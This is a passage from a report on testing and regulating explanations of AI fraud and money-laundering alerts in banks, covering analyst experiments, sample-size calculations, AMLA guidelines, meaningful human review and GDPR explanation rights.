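The score improved accuracy and saved 28 seconds per payment. Fewer escalations would account for about 22 of those seconds, because the researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes.

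The explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy, and SHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, though neither difference from the score alone was significant. The researchers still found no significant differences in regret when they varied their cost assumptions, for example by setting the penalty for a missed fraud anywhere from one to six times its value.

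The analysts' decisions were not measurably worse with placebo explanations than with real ones. The analysts could tell that something was wrong with the placebos, because they rated the information much lower. The placebos came at the end of the experiment, so the analysts may already have learned to ignore explanations.

The real explanations did affect confidence. Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increase for SHAP was not significant.

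### Why the two fraud studies disagree

The two studies differ more clearly on the effect of the score than on the effect of explanations. The score lowered accuracy in the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues but raised it in the later study by Amarasinghe and colleagues. The difference on explanations may look larger than it is because Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 study as having found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. Jesus and colleagues reported that the improvement over the score alone was not significant.

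Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud rate and the choice of measure may explain the different conclusions. But the fraud rate could do so only by changing the analysts' error rates. If those rates had stayed the same in 2021 but only 15% of the payments had been fraudulent, the analysts would have been right about 77% of the time with data alone, 72% with the score and 79% with SHAP, so the score would still have looked harmful and SHAP helpful.

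The fraud rate could also have changed how the analysts behaved, since people who expect little fraud may become confused when half the cases are fraudulent. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the first study had only 200 decisions in each of its first two conditions. The repeat study deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to the analysts' real work.

### Newer studies

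*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used 3,735 decisions from 37 people to compare eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they treat missing features, with a control that had no explanation. The study is limited as a test of fraud analysts because only five participants were professional fraud analysts and only one of the five datasets contained real card fraud. The other datasets covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

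No version of the explanations significantly improved accuracy. The best result was an odds ratio of 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without explanations, that interval would mean they were right about 66% to 80% of the time with them, so a useful improvement remains possible.

Three versions, including conditional SHAP, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50–60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without enough thought. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign, but not evidence that people followed wrong scores more often.

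The study also found that standard measures of faithfulness and stability did not predict which explanations people would find clear or which would make them confident. A bank still needs those measures to find explanations that misrepresent the model, but good scores are weak evidence of how analysts will respond.

Research on language models in fraud work has rarely tested explanations on the people who review alerts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes an evaluation of an AI agent over 500 card-fraud investigations. The evaluation focused on whether the agent recovered the evidence, reasoned consistently and limited how much text it processed. The review recommends also testing usefulness to analysts and the risk of automation bias. The money-mule analysts at OCBC said written summaries helped them form a first hypothesis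 faster, but *Detection, Attribution, Narration* presents this as feedback, not a timed comparison.

The repeat study by Amarasinghe and colleagues is therefore the most relevant of these studies for a bank's fraud team, despite its age. Anti-money-laundering teams have less evidence to draw on, because the studies closest to their work mainly report ratings.

### A protocol for a bank

A bank can run its own test on past alerts, which avoids exposing customers to experimental decisions:

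1. Before the test, write down the main outcome and the smallest improvement that would justify using the explanation.
2. Draw alerts in the proportions that analysts normally see, including cases where the model was wrong.
3. Establish the right answer for each alert without using the model's score.
4. Randomly assign alerts to three conditions: the score alone, the score with the explanation, and the score with a placebo explanation. All three include the normal case data.
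5. Let analysts practise and receive feedback, then mix the conditions so that none always comes last.
6. Record each decision, escalation and review time.
7. Ask the same questions about trust and clarity in every condition, and report the answers separately from performance.

The comparison with the score alone is the most important, because it isolates what the explanation adds. If the bank is also deciding whether to show the score, it needs another condition in which reviewers see only the case data. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that hiding the score from investigators might be one way to avoid bias.

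The placebo shows whether the content of the explanation matters. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts in which even randomly highlighted words improved people's decisions. Without a placebo, a bank could credit SHAP with an effect that any extra prompt would have had. The paper also proposes estimating in advance how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from an explanation, so that a bank can skip the experiment if the gain would be tiny.

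Step 3 is harder for laundering than for card fraud. Some cases have a firm outcome, such as a police seizure order. For the rest, two experienced investigators could each review the full file without the score or explanation, and a third could settle disagreements. The test would then measure agreement with a careful investigation, not whether laundering took place.

A realistic mix also contains few suspicious cases. If 5% of alerts should be reported, analysts could miss one in only about 63 of 1,250 decisions. The bank could add a set with more suspicious cases, but should present those results separately because analysts may behave differently when suspicious cases are common.

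For the cost-weighted outcome, the bank could weight a missed suspicion more heavily than an unnecessary escalation, then check whether the conclusion holds under other weights. The calculation should also include staff costs and harm to innocent customers.

Analysts' attention also varies. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that many participants missed an attention check hidden in the explanation. However, participants who made their first choice in less than two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who took more than 20 seconds. A bank should therefore not discard quick answers automatically, and should set any rule for excluding them before the test.

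### Measuring appropriate reliance

Analysts rely on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, defines over-reliance as making a wrong decision by following an incorrect suggestion, and under-reliance as making a wrong decision by ignoring a correct one.

Suppose a system recommends closing or escalating each of 100 alerts, and is right about 70 of them. An experiment might give these invented results:

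| | Score alone | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst follows a correct recommendation (out of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Analyst follows a wrong recommendation (out of 30) | 12 | 19 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 74 | 74 |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but the explanation made the analysts follow the system more often, whether or not it was right. Over-reliance rose from 12 cases to 19, while under-reliance fell from 14 to 7. If the model later gets worse, these analysts will catch fewer of its mistakes. The bank would also find it harder to present their review as meaningful human intervention.

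*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in a real experiment. People relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Sharma suggests separating reliance on a model's output from reliance on its explanation. Sharma's experiment had no human reviewers, so it cannot show how far the two differ in practice. A bank can measure this by showing analysts the same alert and score, but giving some a good explanation and others one with a deliberate error. If the two groups make the same decisions, they are probably relying on the score or the case file.

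### How many decisions and analysts

Suppose analysts are right 70% of the time with the score alone, and the bank wants to detect an increase to 75%. The number of independent decisions needed in each condition is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.70 and *p*₂ is 0.75. With *z*₁ = 1.96, the test has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there is none. With *z*₂ = 0.84, it has an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The required sample is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions per condition.

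Decisions by the same analyst are correlated because some analysts are more accurate than others. The intra-analyst correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between analysts. At an average accuracy of 70%, even a ρ of 0.02 means that analysts' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

If each analyst works in only one condition and makes *m* decisions, the bank has to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 125 decisions per analyst and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 124 × 0.02 = 3.48. This raises the required sample from 1,250 to about 4,350 decisions per condition, which takes 35 analysts per condition, or 70 to compare two conditions.

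With a correlation of 0.02, one analyst's decisions count as at most 50 independent ones in this design, no matter how many alerts the analyst reviews. The bank would therefore need at least 25 analysts per condition.

In a more practical design, every analyst reviews some alerts with the explanation and some without, so that consistent differences between analysts largely cancel out. About ten analysts could then be enough, each reviewing 125 alerts in each condition. This assumes the explanation helps them all about equally. If it helps new analysts but distracts experienced ones, the bank needs more analysts to estimate the average effect.

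Few banks could spare 70 analysts for a test, and small payment firms may have only two or three. Firms with too few analysts could run a joint test with others that use the same software, or accept that their own test can detect only large effects.

### What a null result means

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a useful benefit or serious harm. A bank should therefore compare the confidence interval with the smallest difference that matters.

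When Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study, accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower with SHAP than with the score alone. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 points worse to 4.5 points better. This is fairly good evidence against a large gain in accuracy for these three analysts.

The same experiment provides much weaker evidence about missed fraud. The analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score alone and 38.4% with SHAP, but the difference was not significant. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the interval for the effect of adding SHAP is wide, from 27 percentage points worse to 5 points better. A bank therefore cannot conclude that adding SHAP is harmless.

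To claim that an explanation makes no practical difference, a bank needs an equivalence test like the one Weerts and colleagues used. If true accuracy is 70% in both conditions, showing that the difference is within 5 percentage points takes about 1,440 independent decisions per condition, which is more than the test for an improvement requires.

### Rating explanations with a rubric

Experts who rate explanations can find problems that a decision test misses, such as a wrong date that did not affect the outcome. Their ratings are less suitable for showing that an explanation improves decisions. In the study by Na and colleagues, 24 professionals rated explanations without having to decide the cases, so their preference for one format does not show that it would have led to better decisions. Some of the reported significance levels also look wrong. With 24 people, a *t*-value of −2.298 corresponds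 to a *p*-value of about 0.03, not below 0.001.

*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts suspicion reports. Six experienced investigators rated its drafts for accuracy and potential time savings, and the study converted the average scores into percentages. These averages don't show whether the investigators agreed, and their estimates of time saved may differ from what timing the work would show.

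A bank has to set its own standard for a good explanation. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts about the AI Act, and several complained that explainability has no agreed definition. A rubric works better if it asks about things that raters can check:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the amounts, dates and names match the case file? | Number of errors |
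| Does the text omit any fact on a list that investigators drew up beforehand? | Number of omissions |
| Does the evidence support the typology? | Yes, partly or no |
| Does the text suggest guilt or a motive without evidence? | Yes or no |
| Could an analyst tell what to check next? | Yes or no |

For the man who deposited cash and sent money abroad, the list of facts might include the income he told the bank to expect and the surname he shares with the payee. A text that left out the surname would have one omission, even if it was well written. Raters should not know which method produced each text, and the sample should include alerts that analysts cleared.

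At least two people should rate each text independently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which they give the same answer, but this can be high by chance if nearly every text passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters both pass 80 of 100 texts, both fail 4, and disagree on the other 16, with each passing 8 of those. They agree on 84%. Each passes 88% overall, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%. Kappa is only 0.24, which suggests that they interpret the question differently. The bank should discuss the disputed texts with them, rewrite the question and try it on new texts.

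Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people. High agreement shows that they apply a standard consistently, but they can still all be wrong. Jesus and colleagues calculated kappa for their analysts' decisions. With the score alone, the analysts agreed on 63% of the payments they all reviewed, but kappa was −0.02, no better than chance. With LIME, kappa was 0.53, the highest in the study, but the analysts caught only 27% of the frauds.

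## Showing a supervisor that the system and its human review work

Supervisors examine individual alerts as well as the whole monitoring system. A bank should be able to take an alert from eight months ago and show what data the model used, why the score crossed the threshold, what the analyst checked and who made the final decision. It also needs evidence of what the system misses and how often reviewers change its results. Much of this evidence cannot be recreated later, so the bank has to collect it while the system is running.

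National authorities supervise most banks and payment firms. AMLA will directly supervise only a limited number of high-risk cross-border institutions from 2028, but its guidelines will influence what every supervisor asks for.

### What AMLA's monitoring guidelines ask for

AMLA published its draft guidelines on 3 June 2026 and the final version six months later. The *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) lists three parts: general principles, a guideline on keeping customer information up to date, and one on monitoring transactions and activities. The available commentary on AI tools describes the June draft, so a bank should check the final wording before relying on that commentary. Paragraph numbers have also changed. The Electronic Money Association cites the draft's passage on sanctions evasion as paragraph 34(e), while Abbott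 Pugh cites the corresponding passage as paragraph 42 of the final version.

The table draws on the association's response and two summaries of the draft, one by the law firm CMS (*AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*) and one by the law blog PayTechLaw (*AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships*). The last column lists suggested evidence for a bank to keep.

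| Subject | June draft | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| All monitoring | Explainable, regularly tested, documented and proportionate | Reasons for each rule and threshold; dated test results |
| AI tools | The firm can demonstrate and explain their role, functioning and outputs | What the tool does in the process, what data it learned from, and what each score leads to |
| Technical detail | Full technical interpretability not required (paragraph 90) | Tests showing that the explanations are faithful to the model |
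| Third-party tools | Enough information for oversight, challenge and explanation (paragraph 91); no unvalidated default settings | Contract terms; tests on the firm's own customers |
| Automatic closure | Only where automated analysis finds nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material risk indicators | Closure criteria; reviews of sampled closures |
| Changes of method | A documented transition and validation process for material changes | Results of the old and new methods on the same customers |

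The duty to explain also covers manual monitoring and simple rules. A bank whose rule flags cash deposits above €10,000 can easily explain why the rule flagged a particular deposit, but it should also be able to explain why the threshold is not €8,000. According to PayTechLaw, the explanation should start from the firm's business-wide risk assessment, its analysis of how criminals could misuse its services. If the firm ranks split cash deposits as a major risk in that assessment, the file should show which rule or model is meant to detect them.

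A bank can support its choice of threshold by reviewing customers just below it. Suppose every score of 0.80 or more triggers an alert, and analysts investigate 500 customers with scores between 0.70 and 0.80 as if they had triggered alerts. If they find two suspicious cases, compared with 25 among 500 customers just above the threshold, the threshold looks reasonable. If they find 20, the bank is missing nearly as many suspicious cases just below the threshold as it finds just above it.

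The draft's statement on technical interpretability allows a bank to use boosted trees or a graph network without following every calculation, but it does not excuse the bank from being able to find out why the model flagged a customer. A bank that chooses a complex model therefore relies more on its faithfulness tests, and should keep the failed tests on file along with the successful ones.

When a bank changes its detection method, the most useful evidence usually comes from running the old and new versions side by side for a period. Suppose that, after investigation, the old rules' alerts lead to 50 suspicion reports and a new model's alerts lead to 48, with 40 reports appearing in both groups. The model missed ten cases that the rules found, and found eight that the rules missed, which the totals alone would not show. A supervisor will probably ask about the ten missed cases. If most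 of them involve the same typology, the bank could keep the old rule for that typology.

### The payment industry's objections

The Electronic Money Association asked AMLA to make clear that firms must assess whether advanced tools would suit them but need not adopt them. It argued that rules or manual checks may work well enough for small firms, and that supervisors should judge how effective monitoring is, whatever technology it uses. CMS similarly says that, under the draft, firms should consider whether AI would help them detect risks, but that having the technology does not prove their monitoring works.

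In its response to the consultation, the Dutch privacy foundation Privacy First (2026) interprets a different passage, on event-triggered reviews, as requiring firms to automate unless this is impossible. The draft's wording probably needed clarifying, since a payments trade body and a privacy group rarely share an objection.

The association also complained that the draft did not define "sufficient information" about third-party tools. It wanted AMLA to confirm that firms do not need a vendor's source code, model parameters or training data, as long as they can understand and challenge the tool and assess its performance. This is mostly reasonable, since few compliance teams could do much with the source code. A firm may not need the training data themselves either, but it should know which countries, periods and types of customer they cover, or it can't judge whether the tool suits its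 own business.

One of the association's examples is blockchain analytics, software that traces cryptocurrency payments. Suppose such a tool gives an incoming transfer a risk score of 87. An analyst can challenge the score if the tool shows that the money passed through a sanctioned exchange two steps earlier, how certain the vendor is that the exchange owns the address involved, and when the vendor last checked. With only the score, the analyst has no basis for disagreeing. PayTechLaw reports that under the draft, a firm should not rely on an external tool for material monitoring decisions unless it understands the tool well enough.

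Another complaint was that the draft's paragraph on data testing gave no minimum scope, method or frequency. More detail would help small firms in particular. Even without it, a bank can start by checking whether all its payments reach the monitoring system, since no test of the model would reveal missing ones. If the bank processes 4.2 million payments in a day and the system receives 4,158,000, then 42,000 go unmonitored.

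The association also objected to the word "materially", which the draft used for data problems, changes in risk and unusual behaviour. Without a definition, national supervisors may apply it differently. For changes to a model, a bank could define the term by the effect on alerts, because even a routine change can matter. In Abolfadl's system, a file conversion raised alerts by 12%. A bank might treat any change as material if it alters more than, say, 1% of alerts on the same data.

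AMLA did not accept all the objections. The association had asked it to delete the requirement that monitoring be able to detect sanctions evasion, arguing that the AMLR contains no such requirement and that checking names against sanctions lists is the main safeguard. According to Abbott Pugh, the final guidelines still expect monitoring to detect evasion through intermediaries and ownership structures. They also let firms keep using commercial data providers, although Privacy First had objected that data brokers are unreliable and often obtain consumer data illegally. AMLA did reject a more prescriptive option that could have required firms to consult specific registers.

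### The case for banning automated profiling

Privacy First wants AMLA to ban the use of automated systems to detect crime, at least until there is proof that they work and safeguards are in place. It cites Amnesty International's June 2026 report *Automating Suspicion*, which concludes that systems for profiling potential offenders breach international law. It also cites the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which called on the government in May 2026 to stop using data-driven profiling to detect fraud and crime. Privacy First argues that this advice also applies to banks because they carry out a public task when they look for money laundering.

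The foundation Privacy First relies on a March 2026 report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, whose title refers to "unknown benefits", to argue that there is no evidence that banks' anti-money-laundering work is effective. Unknown benefits may still be real, but the criticism is fair because banks usually count alerts and reports, and neither count shows whether crime has fallen.

AMLA could hardly have introduced such a ban through guidelines. Article 76(5) of the AMLR allows automated and AI-supported decisions under certain conditions, and guidelines cannot prohibit what the regulation permits. A ban would also leave banks with manual checks and staff reports, which could not cover millions of payments a day and may discriminate too. Privacy First's stronger argument is that banks should have to show that their systems are effective and fair.

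A bank can include evidence on discrimination in its file. Suppose 80,000 of its customers were born in the country and 20,000 abroad, and that over a year analysts cleared 400 people in the first group and 300 in the second after an alert. The rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, so customers born abroad were three times as likely to be flagged and then cleared. This alone does not prove discrimination, because customers born abroad may send more money abroad. The bank should also compare customers in the two groups who make similar payments. If the gap remains, the bank has to find out which features cause it.

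Supervisors may soon ask for this kind of analysis. Privacy First quotes an August 2026 opinion in which the Dutch Council of State advised the government to set out how supervisors will be able to monitor compliance with the new rules against discrimination.

Privacy First also objects that the draft never required human intervention to be meaningful. The AMLR still requires this for certain decisions, but the omission leaves firms with less guidance on how to comply. The foundation doubts that people can meaningfully assess automated systems, because they tend to believe the computer, especially when it confirms their prejudices. If these systems remain in use, Privacy First wants customers to have a full right to challenge them and an independent body to be able to see confidential information and intervene. Such a body would be valuable because the tipping-off ban often prevents customers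 from finding out what they would need to challenge.

### bunq and the freedom to choose a method

A Dutch case shows how far a supervisor can go in telling a bank which methods to use. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, examined how the online bank bunq checked its customers and concluded that bunq was breaking anti-money-laundering law. Part of the dispute concerned the duty to establish the purpose and intended nature of a customer relationship. The central bank thought bunq gathered too little information about this from individual customers. bunq argued that it could meet the duty by using data about its customers and their behaviour, without asking everyone the traditional questions.

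In October 2022, the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal sided with bunq on this point. It reasoned that the law required banks to achieve a result but let them choose how. The central bank therefore had to show that bunq's method failed to achieve that result, and it had not done so. The tribunal upheld some of the other criticisms, including that bunq had not properly investigated the source of politically exposed persons' wealth.

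The tribunal did not decide that a particular model was accurate or that data-driven checks are better than questions, although some accounts present the case as a victory for AI. Nor did it decide how well a bank must be able to explain a model or what a customer may demand to know. It also applied Dutch law based on earlier EU directives, so its reasoning does not bind courts in other countries or settle what the AMLR requires.

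The judgment still helps a bank that can show its unusual method works, but it is much less help to a bank without evidence, because under AMLA's draft, firms using AI tools should be able to demonstrate and explain them to supervisors. Guidelines don't change who has to prove a breach in court, but a supervisor can prove its case much more easily against a bank that cannot explain its own system.

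### How much detail to give a supervisor

In 2021, Kuiper and colleagues found that supervisors took a wider view of explanation than banks did. They recommended separating the requirements for explaining a model from those for explaining the wider system in which a bank uses it. This would prevent a common misunderstanding, in which a supervisor asks about the system and the bank explains the model. For example, a supervisor who asks why nobody investigated the shop owner's deposits for six weeks needs to know about staffing and alert queues, not a list of SHAP values.

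Kuiper and colleagues' interviews predate the AMLR, so a bank should ask its own supervisor what it expects. Until the supervisor answers, it seems safer to keep all ten types of information they listed, because the bank can't later supply material it never recorded.

The Dutch Banking Association's white paper distinguishes tiers of explanation for different audiences. A bank could organise its file in a similar way:

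- a short description of the system, its purpose and its known weaknesses, for directors and for supervisors new to the bank;
- the full model documentation and test results, for specialists;
- a complete record of each alert, for anyone who needs to reconstruct a decision.

Such tiers risk leaving some audiences with almost no explanation. Privacy First concludes from the white paper that Dutch banks see no need to explain anything to their customers. A supervisor can also compare what a bank has told different audiences about the same alert. The explanations may differ in detail but should not contradict each other. For example, if the technical record shows that account age was the main reason for a high score, the analyst's summary should not attribute the score to foreign transfers.

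The bank can also test individual records before its supervisor examines them. Someone outside the monitoring team could pick ten old alerts at random, including some that software closed, and try to reconstruct them from the file alone. For each alert, they would rerun the stored model version on the stored features, confirm the score and threshold, and identify the person or rule responsible for the outcome. If they can reconstruct only seven of the ten, the bank's records have a serious gap.

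### What makes human review meaningful

Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who routinely applies the system's results. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also advise firms to record how much humans are involved and at what stage.

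The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to fraud alerts in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted in 2021 that people had made the decisions. The appeal court instead treated the deactivations as automated decisions, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, or that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

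The judgment concerned drivers, but a bank that closes accounts after fraud or laundering alerts is in a similar position. The bank should have evidence that its reviewers have authority, information and time, and that they record their own reasons, because naming the review team will probably not be enough.

A reviewer's authority depends on the workflow as well as the job description. If a reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click but needs a two-page memo and a manager's approval to reject it, most reviewers will learn to accept it. Accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of completed cases also has a reason not to ask the customer for documents.

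Because a second look at the same score adds little, the reviewer needs information that does not come from the model, such as the payments themselves, the customer's explanation and what the bank knows about the customer's business. The reviewer should also know what information the model doesn't use and what errors it often makes. Some experiments suggest that a score can influence people's judgement, so the bank could ask reviewers to note a first opinion before they see it, at least for account closures.

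Reviewers also need enough time to use this information. A reviewer who completes 160 cases in an eight-hour day, taking no breaks, has three minutes for each. That may be enough to spot an obvious data error, but not to read several months of payments and a customer's reply before closing an account.

The best evidence of a real review is a reason that the model could not have produced. "Reviewed, agree with model" fails this test. For the shop owner who deposited €9,500 four times, a useful note might be:

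> The system recommended closing the account because of four cash deposits in two weeks, each just under €10,000. The till records show cash sales of €38,600 in the same two weeks. The owner says she banks the cash before it reaches €10,000 because her insurance does not cover more than that in the shop. I have seen the policy, and it confirms this. I reject the recommendation. The account stays open, and I will compare her deposits with her sales again in three months.

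The note shows what the reviewer checked, what she concluded and that she was able to overrule the system. A reviewer who agrees with the system should write the same kind of note. The bank should store it with the times the case was opened and decided, the documents the reviewer opened and the system's original recommendation. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell later whether the reviewer changed anything.

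### Signs that reviewers only approve

Near-total agreement with the model is the most obvious warning sign that human review is failing, but it can also occur because the model is usually right. Suppose reviewers accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations to close an account. If a thorough investigation would support only 800 of the 1,000, the reviewers have accepted at least 190 wrong ones. If it would support 985, they may have accepted as few as five. The bank therefore needs an independent estimate of how often the model is right before it can interpret the agreement rate.

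Other signs are easier to interpret:

- Reviewers decide many cases faster than anyone could read the file.
- Many case notes are identical or copy the system's explanation.
- Reviewers rarely open any document except the summary.
- Agreement stays the same after the model gets worse.
- Reviewers almost never overturn a decision, but the complaints team often does.

The last sign needs care because customers who complain are more likely than others to have a good case, so the reviewers' rejection rate and the complaints team's reversal rate are not directly comparable. But if reviewers reject 1% of recommended closures and the complaints team reverses 30% of contested ones, the gap is large enough to justify finding out what the complaints team saw that the reviewers did not.

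The bank can test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them past cases with deliberately wrong recommendations in a training system, where their decisions can't affect customers. If reviewers correct 35 of 50 wrong recommendations, their success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81% if the results are independent. The test should also include correct recommendations, so that reviewers who reject everything don't appear to have good judgement. The bank should not set a minimum number of rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

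### Checking the alerts that software closes

When software closes cases automatically, there is no reviewer to observe, so the bank has to show that the software does not close cases that needed investigation. It can check a sample of closures, but how much this proves depends on the size of the sample.

Suppose software closes 100,000 alerts in a year. The bank draws 300 of them at random, and experienced investigators find that it was right to close every one. It is tempting to conclude that the software makes no mistakes. But if its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in a sample of *n* closures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

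*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 closures, this gives about 1%, so there could still be about 1,000 missed cases among the 100,000.

| Closures sampled, with no misses found | Upper limit for the miss rate | Possible misses in 100,000 closures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the real number may be far lower. The sample of 300 does show that the software is much better than random, but not that its errors are rare enough. If 5% of alerts deserve a suspicion report, software that closed alerts at random would produce about 15 misses in such a sample, and the chance of finding none would be about one in five million.

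The acceptable rate of wrongly closed alerts depends partly on how the software compares with analysts, who also close alerts they should have pursued. To compare them, the bank could mix analysts' closures into the sample without telling the investigators which are which. If 1% of the analysts' closures are wrong and 0.3% of the software's are, automatic closure may be an improvement, but comparing such small rates requires thousands of cases.

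The calculation assumes that the investigators recognise every miss. If they recognise only 70%, the upper limit for 300 clean results rises from 1% to about 1.4%, or 1,400 cases. The investigators should therefore work from the full customer file, without seeing the software's score or its reason for closing the alert.

A random sample also contains few of the riskiest closures. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 alerts scored just below the threshold for analyst review. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 of them. Finding no misses among those 30 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5% in this group, or 950 cases. The bank should draw an extra sample from this group and report it separately, because adding it to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

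The bank can also test the closure software on 500 old alerts that led to suspicion reports and count how many it would have closed. If it would have closed 20, the bank can look for what those 20 have in common. The 500 alerts should not come from the data used to train the software, and they can't reveal types of laundering that the bank has never recognised.

The criteria for closing an alert also need checking. According to CMS's summary of the draft, software may close only cases in which its analysis finds no sign of unusual activity. But every alert exists because another part of the system found something unusual. If a rule flagged the shop owner for four deposits just under €10,000, the software would need a reason that explains those deposits, such as a match with her usual weekly takings. A low overall risk score would not be enough. The bank should store the reason with the record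 of the closure.

Before sampling starts, the bank should also write down what it will do when it finds a miss, because a team that has just found one may be tempted to reclassify it as a borderline case. One miss in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, but the cause matters more than the new figure. The bank should search all its closures for the same pattern, reopen those that match, and send new alerts of that kind to analysts until it has fixed the problem.

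## Giving reasons to a customer or a court

A customer's rights to reasons come from several laws with different triggers, so the same short letter may satisfy one and breach another.

| Right | When it applies | When the bank must answer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a refused payment (PSD2, Article 79) | The provider refuses a payment order | Normally by the end of the next business day | Only "if possible", and not if other law forbids it |
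| Reasons for a blocked card (PSD2, Article 68) | The provider blocks a card | Before the block if possible, otherwise immediately afterwards | Security reasons; other law |
| Copy of personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | The customer asks | Within one month, or three in complex cases | Restrictions in EU or national law; other people's rights |
| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | The customer asks, and the decision falls under Article 22 | Within one month, or three in complex cases | Restrictions in EU or national law; other people's rights |
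| Explanation of a decision under anti-money-laundering rules, and a chance to challenge it (AMLR, Article 76(5)) | From 10 July 2027, if the decision results from an automated process or one involving AI | The article sets no deadline | Does not apply in relation to a suspicion report |

### What the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) decided in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22) that it does. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) is a two-page press release on the case, and the legal database BAILII has the full judgment.

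A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but the enforcement authority thought the company had already told CK enough.

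CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the company still had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the result, the expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated with the same rule over about a year.

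The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court reasoned that people need the explanation to exercise their rights to give their point of view and contest the decision. A statistician might be able to recalculate a score from a formula, but most customers could not find anything in it to dispute. The Court added that a company must explain the decision even if its system is complex.

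The word "actually" matters for banks because it means an explanation must be faithful as well as readable. If the assessment that Dun & Bradstreet sent to CK differed from the real one, the company had to explain the difference. A bank would have the same problem if it raised an alert with one version of a model and explained it with another.

The Court also said that the judges in Vienna could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells CK how far different data would have changed the result. The judgment does not require counterfactuals or guarantee that one is enough. For the man who paid cash into a new account and sent money abroad, removing either the cash deposit or the transfer would have prevented the alert. If the bank mentioned only the transfer, its explanation would be true but incomplete.

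Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that earlier rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only how much weight each factor had across all cases. That no longer looks sufficient, because the Court of Justice has since tied the explanation to how one person's data was used to reach a specific result.

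The judgment covers only decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it does not apply if an analyst really decided to close the account and the bank can show this.

### Secrets that go to a judge first

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported it by generally excluding access to personal data when this would reveal a business secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data has to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The customer should still receive some information.

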